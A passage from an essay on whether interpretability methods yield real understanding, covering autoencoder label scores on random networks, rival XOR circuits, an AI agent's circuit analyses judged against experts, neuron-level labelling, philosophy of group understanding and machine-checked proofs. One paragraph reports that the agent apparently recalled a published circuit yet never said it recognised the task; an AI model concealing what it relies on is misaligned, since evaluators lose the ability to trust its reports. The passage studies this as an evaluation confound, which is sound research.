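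The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each model as released, on the same model before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, with different noise each time a token recurred. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

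On the largest of these versions, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer the team tested, while the control stayed near chance. A reader could not have told from the scores alone which network had been trained.

The labels for the random networks may still have been accurate. Even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder can pick that pattern out, so a label such as "the word 'whale'" would be true. But a true label would not show that the network had learned to do anything with whales.

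Heap and colleagues looked for a measurement that could tell the networks apart. For each feature, they took the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

With logarithms to base 2, a feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features stayed close to single words and did not become more complex with depth. The researchers recommend measuring abstractness with a measure like this and routinely running every pipeline on a randomised network.

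Other studies have found differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that label scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest model, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because a rare word often marks a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way. Label scores can therefore sometimes detect learning, but a high average doesn't establish that a network has learned anything unless it is compared with the average for a random network.

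*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related failure in the autoencoders themselves. The researchers fixed either the directions of the features or their patterns of activation at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the network's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

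In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival explanations.

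### Several explanations of one behaviour

Sometimes rival explanations all pass the same tests. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the standard tests of a circuit single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

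Researchers found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They also found 25 distinct interpretations, each a diagram of logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations exactly.

Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might carry it out. XOR can be built in at least two ways:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

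$$(B \text{ and not } A) \text{ or } (A \text{ and not } B)$$

The first algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are. The second checks whether only A is on and whether only B is on. To test a match, the researchers overwrote the relevant neurons with the values those neurons took on another input, then compared the new output with the one the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed without error, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

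These explanations compete because the researchers fixed the behaviour and the kind of simplification in advance. Many philosophers of science would otherwise not be troubled by multiple explanations, since two accounts can serve different purposes or simplify at different levels. Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people change it. They could adopt stricter criteria if they think understanding needs a single answer, or they could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

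The first response fits the account of understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions. Someone who mastered either algorithm could correctly predict what the network would do if someone changed the neurons that algorithm covers, but would have no grounds for claiming that the network uses that algorithm rather than the other. When a pipeline returns only one circuit and one label, readers can't tell from the output that there is an alternative. Nobody knows how often such alternatives exist in language models, because nobody can enumerate the circuits of a network that size.

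### An agent measured against experts

Researchers can also compare a machine's explanation with one that people have already published. Haklay and colleagues did this for the system that examines a circuit one component at a time, using six circuits that experts had analysed by hand.

| Task | What the network must do | Network | Components | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
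| Indirect object identification | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete a date with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Give the colour of an object described earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

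The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, started with the results of standard measurements on ten prompts and gave a reason for each further experiment it requested. It could patch activations, see where a head attends, and use the logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate state into predictions of the next word. It stopped when it was ready to give a final description. The researchers ran the component analysis three times per task and repeated Claude's grouping of the components five times for each run. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component.

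They judged the results with three metrics:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose description GPT-5, acting as judge, matched to the right one of the experts' descriptions.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the descriptions of whole groups. It is the share of components in each group that the judge's match places correctly, averaged over the groups.
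- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions and compares the groupings. If the experts' groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and the agent's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, the best pairing puts four of the five components in the right place, which gives 80 per cent.

The agent and a much simpler system both did fairly well on these metrics, but neither consistently matched the experts. The simpler system gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for a description in one pass. Letting the agent choose its own experiments made no consistent difference to the scores.

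Haklay and colleagues think the comparison could not measure the value of the agent's extra experiments, though the result could also mean that they were wasted. The agent tested whether a head that seemed to track giving also worked with other verbs, with sentences in which both people act, and with a company and its client in place of Mary and John. The one-pass system cannot test an explanation on new cases in this way. But the metrics measure only agreement with the published answer, so an explanation that improves on that answer gets no credit for doing so.

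The published answer is also sometimes doubtful. Human researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The experts had studied the head on a single task, so their label may hold better there, but it describes the head's general behaviour poorly. Several heads in the entity-tracking circuit also did not consistently behave as the experts had reported.

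The explainer model may also have learned the answers beforehand. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the paper. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original terms, though the one-pass system once described a head as a "name mover". Claude did not acknowledge knowing the entity tracking paper, but it could still guess an algorithm close to the published one.

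To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers gradually corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a shuffled copy,

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled},$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the indirect object task fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain the results. Below that level it hardly changed, either because Claude was remembering or because enough of the real pattern survived the noise. The experiment cannot tell these apart, just as an examiner cannot tell from one correct answer whether a student has worked it out or memorised it.

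### Swapping components instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the network's predictions move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetrical measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

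$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right).$$

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. For a head at average distance $x$ from its own group and $y$ from the nearest other group, the score is $(y - x)/\max(x, y)$, which runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups had an average silhouette score of 0.21, and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the one-pass system's −0.08, so both systems found some real structure, but usually less than the experts had. Results varied widely between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system reached 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts. In four of the five tasks where the researchers used this test, groupings with better silhouette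 scores tended to agree more with the experts.

The swap test makes it harder for a system to succeed by memory or clever guessing, since the answer comes from the network itself. But it checks only which heads belong together, so a system could group all the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 are no longer among the strongest models, so the agent's scores are an outdated measure of what such systems can do. A newer agent might design better experiments, but it has probably also been trained on more of the interpretability literature, which makes the memorisation problem worse.

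Results on individual features suggest that the explainer model's capability matters. In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that revising the original label improved it for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini was the explainer and for roughly 80 per cent with stronger models. Their agent also detected when it had failed to find a single meaning for a feature. In one case, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did almost equally well, and no revision settled which was better.

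The same month, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that checks explanations as part of producing them. One model turns a network's activation into a written description, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so a description that leaves out too much lowers their reward. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to read, although the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

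### Single neurons turn out to be more readable

By late 2026, several groups had evidence that neurons mixing unrelated concepts are less common than the field had supposed. Such mixing had seemed to cause much of the trouble with labels, because no short label can fit a neuron that mixes concepts, and researchers must first train an autoencoder to separate them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

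Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in October that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

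Some apparent mixing of functions was caused by the labelling tools. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions as well. In many of those cases, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues tested labels for such neurons more demandingly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had agents run experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and write descriptions of them. A judge model that read only the description predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier, as the six passages about nurses show.

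Two other results are harder to dismiss. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. They could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. In both tests, the description had to work in an intervention or on a new case. Both tests apply mainly to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to matter most. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

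*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its contribution always lies along the same line. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time.

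One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron's existing machine-written label describes when it is active but does not mention John. A reader who relied on the label could perhaps predict when the neuron fires, but not how switching it off would change the model's output.

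Given these findings, labels need two parts, one for the inputs that activate a neuron and another for what it contributes to the output. The findings also mean that pipelines can label the network's own parts, which avoids the errors that an autoencoder introduces. Such labels already have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

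Critics have questioned how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argued that the choice of prompts affects how interpretable a network appears. This matters because interpretability is meant partly to predict behaviour in untested situations.

In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. inneratom-ai did not test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate but plans to do so next. Even if each of those neurons had a single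 clear job and a correct label, a person following the largest Gemma 3 model through one token would have to read about 286,000 labels.

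## Whether a group can understand what no member understands

People who cannot read 286,000 labels alone might share the work with colleagues. Suppose three people study the invented chatbot that refuses questions about medicines. Anna trains the sparse autoencoder, Jakob runs the circuit discovery and Helen writes the report.

A manager asks Anna, Jakob and Helen whether the chatbot would tell a patient the dose if the patient mentioned a nurse in Portuguese. Anna knows that mentioning a nurse in Portuguese activates a separate feature, usually at about 0.8. Jakob has patched that feature and found that it lowers refusal only half as strongly as the English one. Helen knows that an ordinary question about a dose raises refusal to 1, and that the chatbot refuses above 0.5. Together they calculate that refusal would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the chatbot would refuse. None of them could have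 worked this out alone, and although they all now know the answer, they will need one another again for the next question.

Answering new what-if questions is the first ability in the four-part test. If the three members can also explain the circuit, correct the report and extend it to new cases, but only by working together, it may seem that the team understands the circuit and its members do not.

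### Counting the members who understand

*Group Understanding* (Boyd 2021) distinguishes two accounts. On the deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members understand it. On the inflationary account, whether a group understands something does not depend solely on whether its members do. A philosopher could also reject both accounts and treat all talk of groups understanding things as metaphor.

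On the deflationary account, the team of Anna, Jakob and Helen does not understand the circuit, because none of the three does. The team might understand it on the inflationary account, but that account's definition only rules out one answer to what group understanding depends on. An inflationist still has to say what it does depend on.

Boyd argues for taking groups seriously partly because of what they can do. Hutchins described how the crew of the USS *Palau* brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction. Nobody on the bridge could have done so alone, and the simplest explanation may be that the crew as a whole had the necessary knowledge. People also go to groups for explanations, as they would to an individual expert.

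A group may fail to understand something even when every member understands it. Boyd imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames invading tribes and Tamika blames corruption. Either cause would have been enough, so both historians partly understand the event. But as a pair they cannot give a consistent explanation or agree on what follows from it, and Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand why Rome fell. A deflationist might answer that a visitor who listened to both would hear two true causes. But the visitor would also hear each historian deny the other's cause, and would have to resolve the disagreement without their help.

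Voting creates a second problem. Suppose a lab asks three reviewers whether Helen's explanation of the chatbot is right. The explanation is right only if two premises are both true: the nurse feature is active whenever a message mentions a nurse or doctor, and the feature directly lowers refusal.

| | The feature is active on any mention | The feature lowers refusal directly | The explanation is right |
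|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the explanation that follows from them. If the lab goes by the votes on the premises, it must accept an explanation that only one reviewer believes. If it goes by the votes on the explanation, it rejects the explanation while accepting premises that imply it. Boyd takes the problem from Philip Pettit, who called it the doctrinal paradox, and regards the two procedures as equally plausible.

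Such splits need not be rare. If each reviewer independently accepts each premise with probability 0.8, a reviewer accepts both with probability 0.64, and only the first or only the second with probability 0.16 each. The split requires one reviewer of each kind, in any of six orders, so its probability is

$$6 \times 0.64 \times 0.16 \times 0.16 \approx 0.098.$$

A lab that voted this way on a thousand circuits would expect about 98 splits. Voting on the premises would at least give the lab a consistent position, but only Reviewer 1 could defend it to someone who asked questions.

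Deflationists can do more than count the members who know a fact. In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, Kallestrup (2022) develops a deflationist account of group knowledge that requires enough of the members with authority to decide to know the fact in their role as members, and to know that the others know it too. The last condition excludes cases where members keep what they know secret. If Anna, Jakob and Helen each noticed that a label was wrong but kept quiet for fear of ridicule, it would be odd to say that the team knew. These refinements don't help with the Portuguese question, though, because no member has the whole answer.

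### Holding the rope together

Inflationists have to explain how a group could grasp anything. Boyd assumes that understanding has three requirements: there is a representation of a fact and the reasons for it, the representation is correct, and someone grasps how the reasons support the fact. A team can easily store the representation in a report. But if no member grasps how the reasons support the fact, it is hard to say what it would mean for the team to grasp it.

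Boyd's answer begins with an example of physical grasp. A man falls into a river with a strong current, and a friend throws him a rope. The friend cannot hold him alone, so three others grab the rope and help pull him out. The four together have a grip on the rope that none of them has individually. This shared grip is easy to explain, because each person depends on the others and knows it.

By analogy, a group grasps a fact *p* and its relation to the reasons for it if two conditions hold:

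1. the group represents *p* and the reasons for *p*;
2. the members are "mutually *p*-reliant", which means that they recognise that they are contributing to the shared goal of understanding *p* and could not reach it alone.

The reliance has to be mutual. If the first friend were a bodybuilder who needed no help, the others would just be touching the rope. Similarly, if one student does all the work on a group project, only that student understands the result. In a large laboratory, members can rely directly on only their own small team, as long as the teams rely on one another.

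Boyd illustrates the idea with two garages that employ equally skilled specialists. At Dependable Autobody, the mechanics trust one another and pass each car along in order. At Dysfunctional Autobody, they distrust one another, check the car haphazardly and repeat each other's work. Both garages usually fix the car. But if the brakes and the alignment together cause a noise, only Dependable Autobody could tell the owner why it occurred, because its specialists talk to one another. Boyd concludes that Dependable Autobody has an understanding that Dysfunctional Autobody largely lacks.

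Anna, Jakob and Helen resemble the first garage, but the comparison has a weakness, because interpretability researchers often find mistakes by repeating a colleague's work. Suppose Helen accepts the label "the user is a nurse or doctor" because Jakob used it, and Jakob accepts it because it came with Anna's autoencoder. They trust one another completely, and all three wrongly expect the chatbot to refuse the patient whose nurse is on holiday. Boyd can say that this team does not understand, because its explanation is false. But another team with the same habits, whose labels happened to be correct, would meet both conditions even though it would be no better at noticing an error. If correcting errors is part of understanding, at least one member must be able to catch a colleague's mistake.

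A critic could also say that the garage merely produces understanding, as a panel of scientists does when each explains part of a problem to a visitor who ends up understanding all of it. Boyd replies that no mechanic ends up in the visitor's position, so if anything possesses the understanding, the garage must. This reply works only if there is a single whole understanding to possess. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, rejects a similar step in arguments about group problem solving. When people together solve a problem that none of them could have solved alone, this does not require a further agent.

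Ludwig's description fits the team well, since three people answered the manager and we can explain how without adding a fourth thinker. But Boyd's account captures a loss that a strict count of members misses. If Jakob left, the team could no longer answer such questions, yet a deflationist would have to say that its understanding had not changed, because no member understood the circuit before or after he left.

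### Knowledge on a library shelf

The philosopher Alexander Bird allows group knowledge to be further removed from individuals than group understanding is on Boyd's account. In a case that Kallestrup reproduces, Dr X, a physicist, tries to show that *p*, while Dr Y, a mathematician, tries to prove that if *p* then *q*. An assistant will publish their paper, which concludes that *q*, once both results arrive. Dr X and Dr Y have no other contact, so when the paper appears, neither knows that their joint project has succeeded. Bird holds that the team nevertheless knows that *q*.

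In a second case, Dr N publishes a discovery in a quiet field. Some years later Dr N has died, and the editor, the referees and the few readers have died or forgotten the paper. Later still, Professor O finds it through an index and makes it famous. Bird thinks science knew the result throughout, because anyone who needed it could have found it. Bird calls this social knowledge, and attributes it to social structures that produce statements, have mechanisms to ensure they are true, and supply them for people to act on.

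Jennifer Lackey objects to the idea that a group can know something no member knows. She distinguishes information that people could look up from information that someone has looked up. Until someone reads the paper, the scientists are only in a position to know what it contains. Lackey also asks how a group could act on such knowledge, since groups act through their members and members cannot act on something that none of them knows.

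Kallestrup sides with Bird about the research team and with Lackey about Dr N. Dr X and Dr Y planned how to divide the work, each acted on a result they knew, and together they could easily recover the conclusion. Nobody was connected to Dr N's paper in these ways. If the library had burned down while the paper was forgotten, the supposed knowledge would have disappeared without any change in any scientist. Kallestrup takes this to show that the scientists did not have it.

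A database of machine-written labels is in a worse position than Dr N's library, because no person may ever have examined a particular label, whereas Dr N understood the discovery, referees judged it and a few people read it. On Lackey's view, a research group that owns the database is in a position to learn what the labels report, provided they are true. Bird could perhaps attribute social knowledge to the wider field if automatic scoring counted as a mechanism for ensuring truth. That is doubtful, because the scores can be as high for a random network as for a trained one. Even if it did count, the field would have knowledge but not understanding, because a set of correct labels does not answer new what-if questions.

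### A theory the group holds and its members reject

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives a different argument for collective understanding. Scientists usually understand a phenomenon through something that represents it, such as a theory, a model or a map, which Malfatti calls an epistemic mediator. To understand the phenomenon, they must be able to use the mediator, it must be capable of yielding accurate information, and they must reasonably endorse it. Endorsing a theory means judging it good enough for finding things out. Accepting a theory requires much less, so a dinner guest can accept astrology for an evening just to entertain the others.

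Malfatti first considers a panel of experts who disagree about the nature of COVID-19 and adopt everyone's second-choice theory, which happens to be right. No member endorses the theory, but the panel seems committed to it. Malfatti sees two difficulties with saying that the panel understands: it may only accept the theory, and it was lucky, because another voting rule would have produced another answer.

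The second case avoids both. All the science teachers at a school are like Lilith, who denies that people are warming the climate but teaches the standard theory. They form a research group for a school event and agree to answer pupils' questions from that theory, because the group should follow the scientific evidence. The teachers cannot endorse the theory individually, but the group does, and it would do so again at another school. Malfatti concludes that the group understands climate change, although none of its members does.

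In a note, however, Malfatti concedes that every teacher understands the theory well enough to reason and explain from it. Judged by abilities, the group can therefore do nothing that a single teacher could not, and the teachers lack only conviction. Members of an interpretability team, by contrast, usually endorse the report but can each use only part of it. Malfatti suggests that one could change the example so that the group has abilities its members lack, and refers to Boyd's account for how to do it.

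### When "the team" is more than shorthand

Delarivière asks when it is useful to treat a group as a single thinker, and proposes a test adapted from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. By this test, a group is an epistemic agent if attributing beliefs, aims and problem-solving tactics to it helps an observer explain or predict what it does. To find out what makes a group qualify, Delarivière imagines three groups that all do well in the same carefully designed exam.

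- The *Composite Class* is an arbitrary collection of experts and non-experts who each add their own answers to the paper.
- The *Summative Class* writes down only the answers that all or most of its members agree on, and keeps them consistent.
- The *Expert Planet* has so many inhabitants that each can play the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet then fills in an enormous exam paper with enormous hands.

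An observer gains nothing by treating the Composite Class as one thinker, because its exam paper is pieced together from different members' answers. The Summative Class behaves like one thinker, but the observer could predict its answers just as well by asking its members. The observer needs to consider the group as a whole only on the Expert Planet. The inhabitants there act like neurons, and their own opinions about the exam don't affect the answers.

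Delarivière draws two criteria from these cases. The group's behaviour must show a pattern that an observer can use without knowing what each member is doing, and there must be no straightforward way to translate that pattern into facts about the members. Ned Block used a similar case, with the population of China in place of the planet, to argue that a system could be organised like a mind without having a mind. Delarivière replies that anyone who denies that the planet understands must identify a relevant difference between it and the expert whose brain it copies.

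The second criterion is a matter of degree. Translation is easiest when one member speaks for everybody. It is harder when one member answers the theoretical questions and another does the exercises, and harder still when several members handle different parts of one question. A group may also transform what its members contribute. If one member thinks 3 + 2 is 4, another thinks it is 6, and the group reports the average, neither believes the group's answer, though it is easy to see how their answers produced it.

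Anna, Jakob and Helen clearly meet the first criterion. The manager can treat the team as one knowledgeable colleague and get consistent answers. They hardly meet the second, because anyone can trace the 0.8 to Anna, the one half to Jakob and the threshold to Helen. Their team therefore falls between the Summative Class and the Expert Planet, much nearer to the class. A team that reached its answers by arguing for weeks, until nobody could remember who had contributed what, would be closer to the planet.

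For interpretability, this means that the better a team documents its work, the more easily an outsider can assign each step to a person, and the less reason we have to call the team a thinker in its own right. But documentation does not reduce what the team can do, and it makes mistakes easier to find. Delarivière's second criterion is therefore much more useful for deciding whether "the team" is shorthand for its members than for deciding whether the circuit is well understood. Delarivière leaves open whether any actual group meets both criteria.

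The shared database of labels resembles the Composite Class. Different pipelines may have added entries at different times, and no procedure makes the entries consistent. If a single explainer model wrote them all, the style would be more uniform, but an observer could then predict new entries by studying that model, without considering the database. The entries don't combine to answer the question about Portuguese in either case.

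### If no member understands

Researchers often write that "the community understands" some phenomenon. Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, propose treating such sentences as loose talk, a position they call revolutionary fictionalism. It is fictionalist because a sentence can be appropriate without being literally true, and revolutionary because it concerns how people should use these sentences, whatever they mean by them now. On this proposal, "community C understands phenomenon P" is a convenient way to convey that at least one member of C meets two conditions:

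1. the member understands P partly because of social factors associated with C;
2. the member's understanding has reached others in the way C's norms require, usually through a peer-reviewed publication.

Khalifa and Goldberg give the example of a review article on how hunger affects aggression, in which a single paragraph draws on twelve publications with 67 co-authors. The two scientists who wrote the review could understand far more than they could have discovered on their own, and Khalifa and Goldberg see no need to explain this by positing a collective mind. Publishing a result makes it available to other individuals without turning writer and reader into one thinker.

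The rule can be so permissive that one member's understanding is enough. Copernicus published the heliocentric theory in 1543, when most astronomers believed that the sun went round the earth. Khalifa and Goldberg still accept the sentence "The astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543", especially with the addition that few astronomers could appreciate this at the time.

But the rule does require at least one member who understands. By this standard, the interpretability community partly understands how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John, because Wang and colleagues partly understood it and published their account. If a pipeline has labelled a feature and no researcher has gone on to understand it, saying that the community understands it is wrong even as loose talk. Khalifa and Goldberg would grant that the community has a published label, a good score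 and a complete log, but only as resources that could help a member understand the feature.

The claim that a community understands a whole network is harder to satisfy than claims that it understands individual features. Suppose a thousand researchers each mastered a thousand different features. Someone would understand each of the million features, but there might still be nobody who understood how they work together. In that case, it would be acceptable to say that the community understands each feature, but not that it understands the network, because that claim requires a member who understands the whole network.

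Khalifa and Goldberg limit their argument to whole fields and disciplines and explicitly set aside smaller groups, such as co-authors and laboratories, so their view does not settle the case of Anna, Jakob and Helen. They claim only that fictionalism does at least as well as belief in collective thinkers, and they leave a detailed comparison with rival accounts, such as Boyd's and Delarivière's, for later. If someone extended their rule to the team, Helen could satisfy it by learning enough from Anna and Jakob, before publishing the report, to answer the manager's questions herself.

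### Proofs as a test case

The difference between knowing and understanding is unusually clear in mathematics, because people can know that a result is true from a proof they could not have found or fully followed. The best-known collaborative example is the classification of finite simple groups. A mathematical group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

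Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, argue that the best account of the theorem's standing is "essentially and ineliminably social". Boyd's account, in which people depend on one another for a shared goal, suits such a project much better than counting the members who have mastered all 15,000 pages. Khalifa and Goldberg could still say that understanding comes in degrees, and that some individuals understand the overall strategy with help from the others' articles. The two accounts differ mainly over who understands every detail. Boyd can say that the collaboration does, while Khalifa and Goldberg can attribute that understanding only to a person who has it.

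The classification got its first complete computer-checked proof in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce it. The proof is about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than sixteen months.

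Mathematicians therefore no longer have to trust a hundred colleagues, or a chain between them of the kind Hardwig describes, to be sure that the steps follow. They still have to agree that the formal statement is the classification theorem, so the theorem's standing remains partly social. The check does not add to anyone's understanding of why the theorem is true. To learn what the original mathematicians understood, separately or together, a reader still needs their articles or a better explanation.

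OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, also from October 2026, had no comparable group of human authors who had worked through its parts. Physicists use theories of this family to describe the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof, which came with a version in Lean. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof matched the informal account.

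On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. The committee wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

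Physicists could therefore know that the theory exists before they had worked out together why the proof works. The committee plans to hold meetings to help people understand the result, first for an extended group and later for the wider community. A fictionalist would let the community claim understanding as soon as one physicist understood the result and had properly communicated that understanding. The computer's verdict would not justify that claim, even if the verdict were certain.

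People have to interpret such verdicts with some care. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project in which mathematicians learn Lean, explains that Lean code is an important signal but that AI-written code needs some further tests first. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, but the check is still valuable. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, and the three since retracted for a sign error had no Lean code.

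Nobody has a checker like Lean for labels. Lean can check a proof because people have written down all the rules that a valid step must obey. No such rules determine whether a message "mentions a nurse", and readers could reasonably disagree about whether "the woman who changes my dressings" counts. A test of a label also covers only the texts on which somebody ran the network, whereas a valid proof covers every case to which its theorem applies. Writing labels in the structured notation that Boggust and colleagues proposed makes them less vague, but researchers must still test whether the network behaves as the notation predicts.

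Researchers can sometimes prove facts about the numbers in a network. The formula for the invented chatbot, for example, implies that refusal stays at or below 0.5 whenever $n$ is at least $d - 0.5$. A program could verify that step, and on a network as small as the one for XOR it could check every input. But the result would concern only the number $n$, so it would hold even if the label on $n$ were wrong. Deciding whether $n$ stands for nurses is like deciding whether OpenAI's formal theorem was about Yang–Mills theory, the part of the work that the committee could not leave to the computer. Five experts took about a month to decide this for one theorem, and a pipeline may produce a million features whose labels nobody has tried to check in this way.

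## Whether tools can be part of what understands

Ruth can work out in her head what a circuit of three features will do. An attribution graph of a real language model is usually far too large for that, so a researcher needs it on the screen to answer what-if questions about the circuit. Without the graph, the researcher may remember the main findings but be unable to answer new questions. Perhaps the researcher doesn't really understand the circuit. But some philosophers think a tool can be part of what understands, in which case the researcher and the graph may understand it together.

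### Otto's notebook

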